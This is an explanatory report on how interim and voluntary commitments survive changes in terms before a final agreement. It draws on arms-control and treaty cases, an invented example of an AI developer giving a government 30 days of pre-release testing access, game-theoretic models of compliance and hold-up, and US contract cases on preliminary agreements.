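# Durability of Interim and Voluntary Commitments Before a Final Agreement

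## Interim and voluntary commitments and how they change

An interim commitment is a promise that the parties intend to last only until a final agreement replaces it or a stated date passes. A voluntary commitment is a promise that no law required the party to make. Both are used to put a restraint in place before the full terms are ready. They appear between nuclear powers during arms talks, between industries and regulators ahead of legislation and, in recent years, between governments and AI companies. The final agreement is the contract, treaty, framework or law that the parties expect the interim commitment to lead to, though sometimes it never arrives.

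Negotiations often last long enough that one side comes to want more than it first accepted, or the other wants to give less. A commitment is durable to the degree that, after such a change, it stays in force, those bound by it still comply, and others still rely on it. The phrase "the commitment broke down" is ambiguous because it can describe a promise that expired on schedule, one that its maker abandoned, or one that collapsed after the other side added new demands.

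### Interim, voluntary and binding

"Interim" describes how long a promise should last. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an Interim Agreement on strategic offensive arms (long-range nuclear weapons). The narrative in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) calls it "a holding action". The two countries meant it to last five years, promised to keep negotiating for something more comprehensive, and left the terms of any later agreement open.

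Other interim commitments end with an event instead of a date. In 1995 Greece signed a binding treaty, the Interim Accord, with its northern neighbour, then provisionally called the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia, while the two continued to dispute the neighbour's name. Greece promised not to object to the neighbour joining international organisations, unless an organisation was going to call it something other than the provisional name. The accord was still in force sixteen years later, when the International Court of Justice found by fifteen votes to one, in *Application of the Interim Accord of 13 September 1995* (2011), that Greece had broken its promise in 2008.

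"Voluntary" describes how a promise came about. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, nobody has to make a promise, but whoever makes one has to keep it. In political speech the word often has a weaker sense, that nobody can enforce the promise. A promise can be voluntary in the first sense but not the second. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body that works on codifying international law, concluded in *Unilateral Acts of States* (2006) that a State can bind itself in law by a public declaration alone, if the declaration is clear and specific and shows the will to be bound. The Commission drew on examples such as France's announcements in 1974 that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere and Jordan's waiver in 1988 of its claims to the West Bank. Its principles cover only formal declarations by States, so they don't determine whether a pledge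 on a company's blog is binding.

Whether a commitment is interim is therefore independent of whether it is voluntary. Jordan's waiver was voluntary and permanent. The 1995 accord was interim and binding, but it was also voluntary in that no law obliged Greece to sign it. A statute that forced every AI developer to sign a temporary undertaking would create involuntary interim commitments.

### An invented example: 30 days' access

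Suppose a developer of frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time, promises a government 30 days' access to each new model before release. The promise lasts until a final framework exists. The government's specialists use the time for pre-deployment testing, which is evaluation by an outside body before release. A year later, officials ask for 60 days and the right to delay release.

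The case is imaginary and differs from the real American arrangements of 2026. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes an order that gives the government no authority to block a launch. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House's later framework for testing models' hacking capabilities is also voluntary.

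The officials' request does not change the promise by itself. The developer can decline it and continue with 30 days. The situation changes only if the parties agree on new terms, one of them starts acting as though the terms were different, or the promise expires.

| Change | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Added term | A new obligation, with the consent of those it binds | The developer agrees to 60 days |
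| Specification | A vague existing obligation becomes precise, and no new one arises | The promise was of access "in good time", and the parties settle on 30 days |
| Unilateral tightening | One side demands or imposes more from the other than they agreed, without its consent | Officials treat anything short of 60 days as a breach |
| Unilateral loosening | One side reduces what it had itself promised, without the other's consent | The developer announces that it will give ten days |
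| Expiry | The promise ends on its own terms | The final framework takes effect |
| Tightening one's own promise | One side raises what it owes itself | The developer offers 45 days unasked |

The change in the last row takes nothing from the other side, so it needs nobody's consent. It also gives the promisor no new claim. The International Law Commission holds that a State's declaration creates no obligations for other States unless they clearly accept them. The same reasoning suits the example, where a developer that offers 45 days does not oblige the government to finish testing in that time. If the developer attaches a condition, such as that officials keep their results secret, the offer becomes a proposal for an added term.

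Some recent voluntary commitments have changed in fairly clear ways. In December 2026, the companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord met officials and set dates for parts of it, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). For instance, they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month. This is specification, because the companies accepted dates for promises they had already made. OpenAI, one of the signatories, had agreed under the accord to independent assessment of its safety controls. It later named four outside evaluators and promised them access to source code, training data and unfinished versions of its models, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Naming the evaluators made a vague promise precise. The access may go further than the accord required, in which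 case OpenAI also tightened its promise.

The harder cases fall between the rows. Suppose the developer promised only "adequate" access, and the government announces a year later that adequate means 60 days. The government has only specified the promise if the word could already mean that when the developer used it. Otherwise it has tightened the promise. A year in which both sides treated 30 days as adequate is evidence of tightening. For declarations by States, the International Law Commission resolves doubts about scope restrictively, which favours the party that made the promise. The other half of the demand, a right to delay release, is a new obligation however vague the clause was, because no reading of "access" includes a power to stop a launch.

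Pressure can make it unclear whether a party has consented. Suppose officials hint that the developer might lose government contracts unless it agrees to the 60 days, and the developer then signs. Philosophers commonly hold that a coerced agreement creates no obligation, and many hold that it is no agreement at all. Gilbert (1993), in *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, rejects both claims. She argues that someone who signs at gunpoint may still decide in favour of signing, and that an agreement requires no more will than that. On her view, the 60 days are an added term that binds the developer. On the common view, if the hint amounts to coercion, they are a unilateral tightening despite the signature. Gilbert is writing about everyday agreements, not legal contracts, and a hint about losing business is much weaker pressure than a gun. Still, the disagreement is a reason to record separately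 whether a party consented and what pressure it was under.

In a third variation, parliament gives a ministry the power to require 60 days from any developer, and the ministry uses it. This counts as unilateral tightening because the government now requires more than the developer agreed to, without its consent. But the extra days come from the statute, not the promise, so a developer that renounced its promise in protest would still owe the full 60 days. It might do better to argue that the statute is the final framework and that its promise has therefore expired. The parties in the example didn't specify what would count as the final framework, a fairly common omission, so this point remains open.

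One act can also fall under two headings. At the 2008 NATO summit in Bucharest, Greece made settling the name dispute the "decisive criterion" for its neighbour's admission. This imposed a condition on the neighbour that the accord did not contain, and it was also a retreat from Greece's own promise not to object.

### In force, obeyed, relied on

Durability covers three questions, which can have different answers: whether the obligation still exists, whether the parties still do what they promised, and whether others still plan on the assumption that they will.

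The 1995 accord shows that a commitment can be broken and still remain in force. After it took effect, the neighbour joined several organisations to which Greece belonged, so Greece appears to have kept its word for years. Greece broke it in 2008, but the obligation remained in force, which is why the International Court of Justice could find a breach. Domestic and international law can also differ on whether a commitment is in force. In 1952 Colombia's foreign minister sent Venezuela a diplomatic note about sovereignty over the Los Monjes archipelago. The note later proved void under Colombian law because the minister had no authority to make the commitment, but the International Law Commission records that Colombia has not challenged its validity internationally.

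The 30-day promise, the developer's conduct and officials' reliance on the promise can diverge in other ways. If the final framework takes effect with no clause on access, the promise expires, but the developer might keep giving 30 days' access because its own engineers find the testing useful. If the developer delivers every model on time while its executives talk publicly about stopping, cautious officials would build a way to test models after release. They would then no longer rely on the promise, even though it was still in force and fully obeyed. It is more dangerous if officials have let their other sources of information lapse, because they may be relying on a promise that the developer has already decided to drop.

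Reliance can itself help keep a promise in force. Philosophers disagree about what makes breaking a promise wrong, as Scanlon (1998) describes in *Promising*. Some see a breach of the rules of a social practice, and others see a direct wrong to the person whose expectations the promisor disappoints. If the second group is right, breaking a promise that others have relied on is worse than breaking one that everybody had stopped believing. The International Law Commission also gives reliance some legal weight. A State may not withdraw a binding declaration arbitrarily, and whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends partly on how far others have relied on the declaration, as well as on any terms on revocation and any fundamental change of circumstances.

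### Does tightening release the other side?

When one side demands more, the other often replies that it no longer owes anything. Ordinarily, only the person who received a promise can release the other from it, and Ronquist's *Conventionalism and the Wrong of Promise Breaking* treats this as part of what people take promising to be. The government in the example wants more access, so it has not released the developer. The developer therefore has to claim that the government forfeited its right to the 30 days by its own conduct. If that is correct, the developer's departure is not unilateral loosening.

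1. The developer gave its promise in exchange for one from the government, so that each depends on the other.
2. The government's side of the exchange included accepting 30 days as enough until the final framework.
3. By insisting on 60 days and a right to delay release, the government broke its side.
4. The change was material, meaning that it went to the substance of the arrangement and not to a detail.
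5. Leaving altogether is a proportionate answer to a change of that kind.
6. Therefore the developer no longer owes the 30 days.

The weak points are the exchange, the materiality and the proportion (premises 1, 4 and 5).

The developer may have published its pledge without the government promising anything in return. In that case, the government has no promise to break. Its demand may be greedy, but whether the pledge still binds the developer depends on other factors.

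Two promises may not be enough to make an agreement. Gilbert imagines Mike and Jane, who agree that he will walk the dog at three and she will feed it at five. If their agreement consisted of two unconditional promises, one from each, Jane would still have to feed the dog even if Mike broke his promise to walk it. Gilbert thinks that this misdescribes ordinary agreements, in which the two obligations begin and end together. She proposes that an agreement is a joint decision resting on a joint commitment. Neither party can cancel it alone, but a breach by either ends it for both.

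Her account supplies the step the release argument needs, but only once somebody breaks the joint commitment, which keeps its full force until then. Officials who ask for 60 days are asking to revise the joint decision and have not yet broken it. They would break it by refusing a model delivered 30 days in advance, if they had agreed to accept one.

Philosophers who defend the older view that an agreement is an exchange of promises reply that Gilbert considered exchanges only in a thin sense. *Agreement as Joint Promise* (2011) argues that the promises depend on each other in cause and motive, because each party promises in the belief that the other will promise in return. That explains how the two promises came about, but it would take further argument to show that one lapses when the other is broken. The developer could have avoided this dispute by promising 30 days on condition that the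 government asked for no more. Gilbert objects to agreements made up entirely of conditional promises, since two people who each promise to act only if the other acts have no reason yet to begin. That objection does not apply to a single written condition on one side.

The government's demand for a right to delay release is much easier to call material than its demand for another 30 days. The effect of the extra 30 days depends on the developer's schedule. A company that finishes its models two months before launch would hardly notice, but one that ships within weeks might lose its lead over a competitor. A right to delay release changes the arrangement itself, because the original promise only let the government examine a model. A developer may well have offered that access precisely because it kept control over the release.

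The International Court of Justice rejected Greece's version of the release argument partly because the one breach Greece could prove was minor, and partly because nothing showed that Greece had acted in response to it. The second reason suggests adding an assumption to the list above, that the party is leaving because of the tightening. If a developer had already decided to end access, the government's demand is only a pretext and does not release the developer from its commitment.

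The premise that withdrawal is proportionate may be the hardest to defend, because the developer has milder options. It can refuse the extra days and keep giving 30 days of access, or it can withhold one model until officials drop the demand. If the government cannot impose its terms, refusing is enough, since the developer has lost nothing. If the government does have the statutory power, leaving the voluntary commitment does not free the developer from any obligation. The argument is strongest when officials cannot compel 60 days but can withhold something they promised in return for 30, such as warnings about foreign attempts to steal the developer's models. If they did, the developer would be giving access for nothing, and ending that access would be roughly proportionate to its loss.

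There is still a case for a harsher reply. If a developer responds to every excessive demand by calmly continuing with 30 days, officials risk nothing by making another, and access may be all the developer has to bargain with. This is a reason to want the power to leave, but it does not show that the obligation has lapsed.

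## Incentives to keep a provisional promise when terms are added

A developer that has promised a government 30 days' access may still find it profitable to stop providing it. Game theorists analyse this temptation with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two parties gains by breaking its promise whatever the other does, but both are better off if both keep their promises than if both break them. Neither has a reason to comply if they play only once, but if they play repeatedly, a party that breaks its promise may lose the other's future cooperation, and that loss can outweigh the gain.

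### When keeping the promise pays

Suppose that, in exchange for access, the government warns the developer about attempts to steal its models. Each new model is one period. If both sides comply, each gets a payoff R. A party that breaks its promise while the other complies gets a larger payoff, T, for that period. The developer would get T by launching at once while still receiving the warnings. After that, the other side stops cooperating for good, and each gets P, which is less than R, in every later period. Let d be the weight a party puts on the next period relative to this one. If d = 0.9, a unit next period is worth nine-tenths of a unit now.

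Keeping the promise for ever is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). Breaking it is worth T + dP/(1 − d). Keeping it is at least as good when R ≥ (1 − d)T + dP, or, rearranged:

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The numerator is the immediate gain from breaking the promise. The denominator is that gain plus the amount a side loses in each later period because of the breakdown. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, for both sides.

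Now let the government insist on 60 days, and suppose this moves one unit per period from the developer to the government. The developer's R falls to 2 and its threshold rises to 3/4, or 0.75. The government's R rises to 4 and its threshold falls to 1/4, or 0.25. Officials who judge the arrangement by their own interest in it will think it sturdier than before, while the developer has become more likely to leave. (If the tighter terms also raised what the government could gain by cheating, from 5 to 6, its threshold would be 0.4, still lower than at the start.)

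The arrangement can survive the stricter terms. A developer with d = 0.9 would comply under either set of terms, while one with d = 0.6 would comply only under the original ones. Even when d is above the threshold, complying is worthwhile only if each side expects the other to comply, since nobody gains by keeping a promise to a partner who has stopped keeping theirs.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives an equivalent condition for agreements between states. He also finds that lopsided deals are harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms has more to gain by reneging. The weight on the future in his condition depends partly on how long a breach would go unnoticed. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a party with a threshold of 0.5 complies if the other side would notice a breach within about 6.9 years. With a threshold of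 0.75, the limit is about 2.9 years. Added terms that raise a party's threshold may therefore require faster monitoring.

Permanent breakdown is a severe punishment, so a government might prefer to suspend its warnings temporarily. With d = 0.9, a two-period suspension is enough to deter the developer from cheating under the original terms. Under the tightened terms, four periods are needed, because the developer gains more by cheating and loses less in each period of suspension.

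### A promise that something else will replace

Let h be the probability that a final agreement replaces the interim commitment before the next period, and assume for now that the final agreement does not depend on how anyone behaved in the interim. A party's payoffs after replacement are then the same whether or not it kept its promise. Its only reason to comply is the chance that the interim commitment continues, so the effective weight on the future is d(1 − h).

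With d = 0.9 and h = 0.25, that weight is 0.675. The developer therefore keeps the 30-day promise, which has a threshold of 0.5, but breaks the 60-day one, which has a threshold of 0.75. The government's threshold is only 0.25, so it has an incentive to continue. The 30-day promise holds if the parties expect the arrangement to last at least 2.25 periods, and the 60-day promise holds if they expect it to last at least six.

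A fixed end date seems to weaken the incentive to cooperate even more. In the last period neither side has any future cooperation to lose, so both cheat. Because they expect this, they also have no reason to cooperate in the period before, and the same logic applies to every earlier period. Fearon gives this problem little weight in practice because small changes to the game remove it, such as making the parties unsure which period is the last. Interim agreements often have that uncertainty, since negotiators can extend them.

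The result changes if a developer with a clean record gets a one-off benefit, such as lighter inspections, when the final agreement arrives. In the example, a benefit worth one and a third units is just enough to make the 60-day promise worth keeping. This incentive works only if the developer believes that whoever writes the agreement will remember its record and reward it.

An added term can also leave both sides better off. The extra 30 days might lower the developer's payoff by one unit but give government testers time to find security flaws whose repair raises it by two. If the government also gains one unit, R rises to 4 for both sides and both thresholds fall to 0.25.

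| Terms | Developer's threshold | Government's threshold | Does the developer comply at 0.9? | At 0.675? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| One unit moves to the government | 0.75 | 0.25 | Yes | No |
| Both gain one unit | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes | Yes |

The new benefit has to depend on compliance. If the developer would receive it even after a breakdown, T, R and P all rise by one and the developer's threshold stays at 0.5. A government that offers general goodwill in return for more days may therefore not make the promise any more durable.

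### Hold-up

P may fall as the arrangement goes on, because taking part costs money that a party cannot get back. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrate the danger with an owner who installs a printing press for a publisher that agrees to pay $5,500 a day. The owner breaks even, because running the press costs $1,500 a day and the investment another $4,000. The only other customer at that site would pay at most $3,500.

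Once the press is installed, the publisher can claim that business is bad and offer slightly more than $3,500. The owner does best to accept, although he would never have installed the press at that price, and the publisher gains almost $2,000 a day. This is hold-up, which means demanding better terms after the other side has made investments it cannot recover. Without the other customer, the publisher could push the price down to $2,500 before the owner would do better by moving the press elsewhere.

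The owner can do the same to the publisher. A newspaper cannot wait for another press, so the owner may get a higher rent by threatening to remove the machine, even if removing it would be illegal. Klein and colleagues point out that newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can plan further ahead and print anywhere in the country, generally do not. They build on the economist Oliver Williamson's idea of "ex post small numbers opportunism", which can arise because a party may have many possible partners before it invests but hardly any afterwards.

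A developer that builds a secure facility for government testers and plans its launches around a 30-day wait is in the press owner's position, because the facility is useless if the arrangement collapses. If this lowers the developer's P from 1 to −1, its threshold after the tightening is 0.5 instead of 0.75, and it will accept a 60-day wait even at an effective weight of 0.675. The developer keeps its promise mainly because it has no good alternative. Developers who foresee this will spend less on the facility or keep a way of launching without it. The government runs a similar risk if it hires specialists whose skills are useful only with one company's models.

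A term that protects one side from hold-up can expose the other to it. In 1919 the car maker General Motors signed a ten-year contract with Fisher Body, which made closed metal car bodies. Fisher needed expensive, specialised machines, so General Motors promised to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher. Because this promise would have let Fisher overcharge, the contract also set the price at cost plus 17.6 per cent, barred Fisher from charging General Motors more than other customers, and sent price disputes to arbitration. Demand for closed bodies then soared, which neither company had expected, and the terms they had agreed to caused trouble. As Klein and colleagues tell it, General Motors thought the price had become far too high, and Fisher refused to build plants next to General Motors' assembly lines. By 1924 General Motors found the relationship intolerable, and in 1926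 the two companies merged.

Klein and colleagues' alternative to a merger follows the logic of a repeated game. A buyer can pay a supplier somewhat more than necessary for as long as the supplier keeps its promise, so that the supplier would lose more by cheating than it could gain. This premium has to be larger when a breach takes longer to detect or the relationship is likely to be shorter. Interim arrangements are short by design, so they require a relatively large premium.

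### The ratchet effect

A developer that complies by handing over every model early also shows officials that it could do more, and they may require more in the final framework. The ratchet effect occurs when good performance brings harder targets and so gives people a reason to perform or disclose less. Economists first noticed it in Soviet planning. Bhaskar recounts in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* that a factory that met or exceeded its target received a higher one in later years. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) modelled how such a factory weighs a bigger reward now against more ambitious targets later.

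*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) adds a planner who does not know how efficient a factory is and cannot commit to future terms. In a version with simple numbers, the planner pays a factory 2 for each unit of output and deducts a fixed charge of 2. Producing y units costs an ordinary factory y²/2 and an efficient one y²/4. An ordinary factory does best by producing 2 units, at which it breaks even.

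An efficient factory earns the most in the first year, 2, by producing 4 units. But the planner then knows that the factory is efficient and raises the fixed charge to 4, so the factory earns nothing in the second year. If the factory instead produces 2 units in the first year, it earns only 1, but the planner mistakes it for an ordinary factory and leaves the charge unchanged. In the second year the factory then produces 4 units and earns 2.

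| Efficient factory's choice in year one | Year one | Year two | Total with d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce 4 units | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Produce 2 units, like an ordinary factory | 1 | 2 | 2.8 |

Hiding costs the factory 1 now and brings it 1.8 later. It would reveal its efficiency only if d were 0.5 or less. The planner could also make hiding unprofitable by raising the first-year payment to about 2.7 per unit and adjusting the charge so that an ordinary factory still broke even. Freixas and colleagues show that an efficient factory gains less from hiding when the planner remains suspicious of low output, so it may hide only some of the time. They also find cases in which the planner does best to set first-year terms that ordinary factories cannot meet, because this makes it harder for efficient ones to pass for ordinary. A government that did this to developers would learn more about the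 strongest companies but lose the weaker ones from the arrangement.

A developer that cares more about the future therefore has more reason to keep its promise, but also more reason to conceal how easily it could do better. Officials might see a company comply with the 30 days for years and never discover that it could have managed 60 with little difficulty.

The planner would do better if he could promise in advance how he would revise the terms. Freixas and colleagues suggest that planners rarely do so because they can change their minds, their successors may not feel bound, and a plan covering every contingency would be expensive to write. Laffont and Tirole (1988) note that, because events are hard to foresee, organisations give some members discretion, and those members can then use whatever others reveal to them. Turnover is a particular problem for governments. An official who sincerely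 assures a developer that 30 days will remain the standard may be out of office when parliament drafts the law.

Experiments confirm that people respond to this incentive, at least in some conditions. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found substantial ratchet effects among participants when there was no competition in the labour market. Competition nearly eliminated these effects, whether it favoured firms or workers. A developer dealing with its own national government is closer to the condition without competition, because for most purposes it has no rival government to turn to.

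Evidence from inside companies is less favourable to the theory. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) shows that the tests in earlier studies could detect a ratchet effect where none existed. The managers it examined tended to receive seemingly easier targets after performing well, particularly where long-term commitments were more credible. A government with a record of not demanding more from good performers might therefore face little concealment.

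### Easier to enforce, harder to reach

Fearon's main argument is that before states can enforce an agreement, they have to choose among many possible ones, and they disagree about which one they want. He models this as a war of attrition, in which two states each hold out for the version they prefer and both go without any agreement until one gives way. He is objecting to earlier work by political scientists, who had often treated cooperation between states as a repeated prisoner's dilemma and concluded that a long future makes it more likely.

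A longer future makes holding out more attractive. A state would enjoy the better version of the agreement for longer, and if it cares almost as much about next year as about this one, it loses little by waiting. In one of Fearon's examples, the better version is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one, measured against having no agreement, and both states discount the future by 10 per cent a year. In the equilibrium with the most delay, they settle within a year about 63 per cent of the time, and the average wait is one year. If the discount rate falls to 5 per cent, the average wait rises to two years, and at 1 per cent to ten.

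Fearon interprets the early Cold War this way. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States a bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles knew the arms race was costly but expected the Soviet Union to give up first. Trade negotiators also wait. In the Kennedy Round of tariff talks, negotiators made the concessions that produced the 1967 agreement just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out.

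Fearon finds that states settle faster when they expect an agreement to be short-lived, because less depends on its exact terms. This helps explain why parties make interim commitments at all. An added term can remove that advantage. If the developer expects the 60 days to carry over into the final framework, it is bargaining over all its future models and has good reason to resist a demand it might have tolerated for a year.

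One benefit of a delay in the final agreement is that the interim arrangement lasts longer. If h in the earlier example falls from 0.25 to 0.1, the effective weight rises from 0.675 to 0.81, and the developer would keep even the tightened promise. Conversely, news that a final agreement is close can weaken the commitment that was supposed to last until then.

A long time horizon can also undermine cooperation if one side expects to grow stronger. Tingley studies bargaining in which the side that is gaining strength cannot credibly promise not to use it later. In that setting, the more the other side values the future, the more reason it has to choose conflict now. A developer that expects the government to acquire new legal powers might likewise leave while it still can, even if it is satisfied with the present terms.

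Fearon's result is less general than his enforcement condition because it depends on there being only two possible agreements. In standard models, bargainers who know each other's payoffs and can split the difference agree at once, while the results for bargainers with private information are mixed. His historical cases illustrate the argument but do not test it, since he could only roughly compare how long states expected different agreements to last. Still, his work gives good reason to be cautious about counting voluntary agreements as progress. If neither side expects an agreement to be enforceable, both have little reason to bargain hard and may quickly sign something vague.

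### Beyond two parties with known payoffs

These models represent each developer or government as a single actor with one set of preferences. Freixas and colleagues call this simplification an unavoidable first step and add that incentives depend on how a firm passes them on internally. A developer's security staff may value the government's warnings while its sales staff care mostly about the launch date, so the company's threshold can change when a manager is replaced. Within the government, the ministry that benefits from access may not control the legislature that adds terms, so a developer that punishes the ministry for a new law may be punishing people who weren't responsible for it.

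The two sides also don't know each other's payoffs. Suppose officials believe the developer would gain 5 by breaking the 30-day promise, but a competitor's imminent launch has raised the figure to 8. The developer's true threshold is then 5/7, or about 0.71, so at an effective weight of 0.675 it breaks the promise even though nobody has changed the terms. Klein and colleagues expect opportunism in this situation, where the party that might cheat sees a larger gain than its partner has allowed for. Because a promise can fail this way without any change in terms, a breakdown soon after a tightening is weak evidence that the tightening caused it.

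The models also leave out resentment. In the theory of contracts as reference points, by contrast, the agreed terms shape what each party feels entitled to, and a party that feels short-changed may do less than it could.

Reputation is perhaps the most important factor that the two-party calculation leaves out. If the developer would also lose customers, staff or the trust of other governments by breaking the 60-day promise, it may keep the promise even when breaking it is the better choice in that calculation. In the example, a one-off loss of slightly less than one unit is enough to change the result. Klein and colleagues make a similar point about the last period of a contract. A firm with a valuable brand name still has something to lose when a particular relationship ends, and people who belong to the same church or country club can punish a cheat in ways that a single trading partner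 cannot.

Outsiders can also reward a party for walking away. Freixas and colleagues observe that parties who bargain repeatedly want to seem tough to avoid inviting harder demands. A developer with similar arrangements in several countries may leave one because of a 60-day requirement it could easily meet, since the other governments are watching what it will accept.

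## What the law protects before a final agreement

A party that can sue over a broken promise does not have to rely on the threat of ending cooperation. If the government had to compensate the developer for breaking the 30-day arrangement, it would gain less by doing so, and its threshold for complying would fall. Courts protect unfinished agreements between companies more than many negotiators expect. They protect companies less reliably when a government changes the rules, and a State whose treaty partner breaks its word often has no court to go to. A company's public pledge is usually not a contract, so enforcing it requires some other law.

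### Unfinished contracts between companies

In 1982 Tribune Company, which owned New York's *Daily News*, was selling the newspaper's building and wanted to borrow $76 million as part of the deal. Five of the six lenders it considered suitable turned it down. The sixth, the Teachers Insurance and Annuity Association, offered a 14-year loan at 15.25 per cent. Its letter called the arrangement a "binding agreement", although the two sides still had to write the full loan documents. Tribune's lawyer advised against signing a letter with those words. Tribune needed a firm commitment quickly, so it signed anyway, adding that its board would have to approve.

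Interest rates then fell sharply. Tribune refused to meet Teachers to finish the documents unless Teachers agreed to a new condition that Tribune would borrow only if it could keep the loan off its balance sheet. Teachers sued, and Leval (1987) ruled for Teachers in *Teachers Ins. and Annuity Ass'n v. Tribune Co*.

Leval, a federal judge, distinguished two kinds of binding preliminary agreement, which lawyers now call Type I and Type II. In a Type I agreement, the parties have agreed on everything they thought needed negotiating and only want a more formal document. Either party can demand performance, even if they never draw up that document. In a Type II agreement, which Leval called a "binding preliminary commitment", the parties have agreed on the major terms and promised to negotiate the rest in good faith. Either party can demand that the other negotiate towards a contract on the agreed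 terms, but cannot demand that it carry out the deal itself.

Parties bound to negotiate in good faith may bargain hard over what they left open. If they fail to agree, or both lose interest, neither owes the other a deal. But neither may renounce the deal, abandon the talks or insist on conditions that do not fit what they have already agreed. Tribune broke the duty by insisting on its accounting condition. Its board's right of approval did not excuse this, because Leval read the right as a power to check the details, not to drop a loan that had become expensive.

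Teachers had also asked for too much at one stage, when it sought to attach conditions to Tribune's right to repay the loan by handing over the mortgage on the building. Tribune insisted that this right was unconditional. Leval remarked that if the talks had collapsed because Teachers insisted on conditions incompatible with the initial agreement, Tribune might have had a claim against Teachers. Teachers dropped the demand, so Leval did not have to decide the question. A party to a Type II agreement can therefore ask for more than the agreement gives it without breaching, but it can breach by refusing to continue unless the other side accepts.

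The same lender had won a similar case a year earlier against a property developer named Butler. Its letter to Butler prohibited early repayment for some years, and the lender later proposed a fee for borrowers who repaid early because they had defaulted. The letter did not mention the fee, but without one a borrower could have escaped the prohibition by defaulting, so the judge treated the fee as within the scope of the original terms. Butler could have objected to the amount, but he broke the agreement by refusing to discuss it. In this report's terms, the lender proposed a specification, whereas Tribune demanded an added term.

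A later case in Delaware shows how much a breach can cost. In late 2005 SIGA Technologies was running out of money to develop an antiviral drug for smallpox and negotiated a two-page term sheet with another biotechnology company, PharmAthene, for a licence to the drug. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Update* (2013), the term sheet was unsigned and had the footer "Non Binding Terms" on each page. PharmAthene then lent SIGA $3 million, and the two companies agreed to merge. Both the loan contract and the merger agreement required them to negotiate a licence in good faith in accordance with the term sheet if the merger fell through.

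SIGA's drug soon did well in a trial on primates, and the US National Institutes of Health awarded the company $16.5 million to develop it. SIGA ended the merger agreement after its deadline passed. In November 2006 it sent PharmAthene a draft with much harsher terms, which the Delaware Supreme Court later compared with the original ones.

| What PharmAthene would pay | Term sheet, January 2006 | SIGA's draft, November 2006 |
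|---|---|---|
| Upfront and other licence fees | $6 million | $100 million |
| Payments at development milestones | $10 million | $235 million |
| Royalties on sales | 8 to 12 per cent | 18 to 28 per cent |

SIGA refused to keep negotiating unless PharmAthene gave up the term sheet as a starting point, arguing that the footer left it free to do so. The Delaware courts accepted that the term sheet was not binding by itself, but held that the two signed contracts obliged SIGA to negotiate in accordance with it. They found that SIGA had acted in bad faith because it regretted the price after the drug became more valuable.

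The courts took longer to settle the damages. In 2011 the trial judge considered PharmAthene's lost profits too speculative for a lump sum and instead awarded it half of SIGA's net profits from the drug for ten years, after the first $40 million. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that remedy in 2013 and held that PharmAthene could recover expectation damages, which put the victim in the position it would have been in under the finished contract. To award them, a court must be reasonably certain that the parties would have reached agreement without the bad faith, and reasonably certain of the size of the loss (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2013). The trial judge then set the damages at $113 million plus interest, and the Supreme Court upheld the award in December 2015 (JD Supra).

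One judge dissented. According to Morris James' *Supreme Court Upholds Expectation Damages Award For Breach of A Preliminary Agreement*, the judge pointed out that in such cases courts elsewhere had allowed only reliance damages, which compensate the victim for what it spent. The majority applied a "wrongdoer rule", under which a victim of bad faith needs less exact proof of the amount it lost. The choice between the two measures has a large effect on incentives, because with reliance damages SIGA could have refunded PharmAthene's expenses and kept a drug it now valued far more highly.

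### When an agreed change does not bind

PharmAthene rejected the harsher terms, but a party with fewer options might accept them. In 1900 fishermen signed on in San Francisco to catch salmon in Alaska for the Alaska Packers' Association, for $50 or $60 each plus two cents a fish. Once there, they stopped work and demanded $100. The company could not find replacements during the short season, so its superintendent signed an agreement to pay it. In *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico* (1902), a federal appeals court held that the company did not owe the extra money. American courts normally enforce a promise only if something is given in exchange for it, which is called consideration, and the men had offered only the work they already owed.

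This rule does not distinguish well between extortion and honest adjustment. Under it, a company that willingly raised its workers' pay after a storm made the job harder would not have to keep its word, while an extortionist could satisfy the rule by offering a trivial extra service. Nearly all American states have abandoned the rule for sales of goods by adopting Section 2-209 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that makes a modification binding without consideration. The official commentary still requires good faith and rules out changes that one side extorts without a legitimate commercial reason. For other contracts, many courts will enforce a change without consideration if it is fair given circumstances the parties had not anticipated.

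A modification that passes these tests may still fail because of duress. In *Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971), a case of hold-up, a supplier of radar parts threatened to stop deliveries unless its customer, Loral, paid higher prices and gave it a second contract. Loral faced penalties if it delivered radar sets late to the US Navy. It asked its other approved suppliers, found none that could deliver in time, and gave in. New York's highest court let Loral recover the extra money because the supplier had threatened to break an existing contract when Loral had no adequate alternative. A threat not to do business in future is usually lawful. Someone who signs under duress has to object promptly once the pressure ends, or a court may conclude that they accepted the new terms.

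### When a government changes the rules

A government, unlike SIGA, can change the law. During the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, so many savings banks failed that the federal fund insuring their deposits could not cover the losses. Regulators encouraged healthier institutions to take over failing ones. In return, they let the buyers count the gap between a failing bank's debts and its assets as "supervisory goodwill", an asset that buyers could use to help meet their minimum capital requirements and write off over decades. In 1989 Congress restricted this treatment so severely that many buyers fell short of the requirements. Regulators seized some of them, including two of the three whose case against the government reached the Supreme Court.

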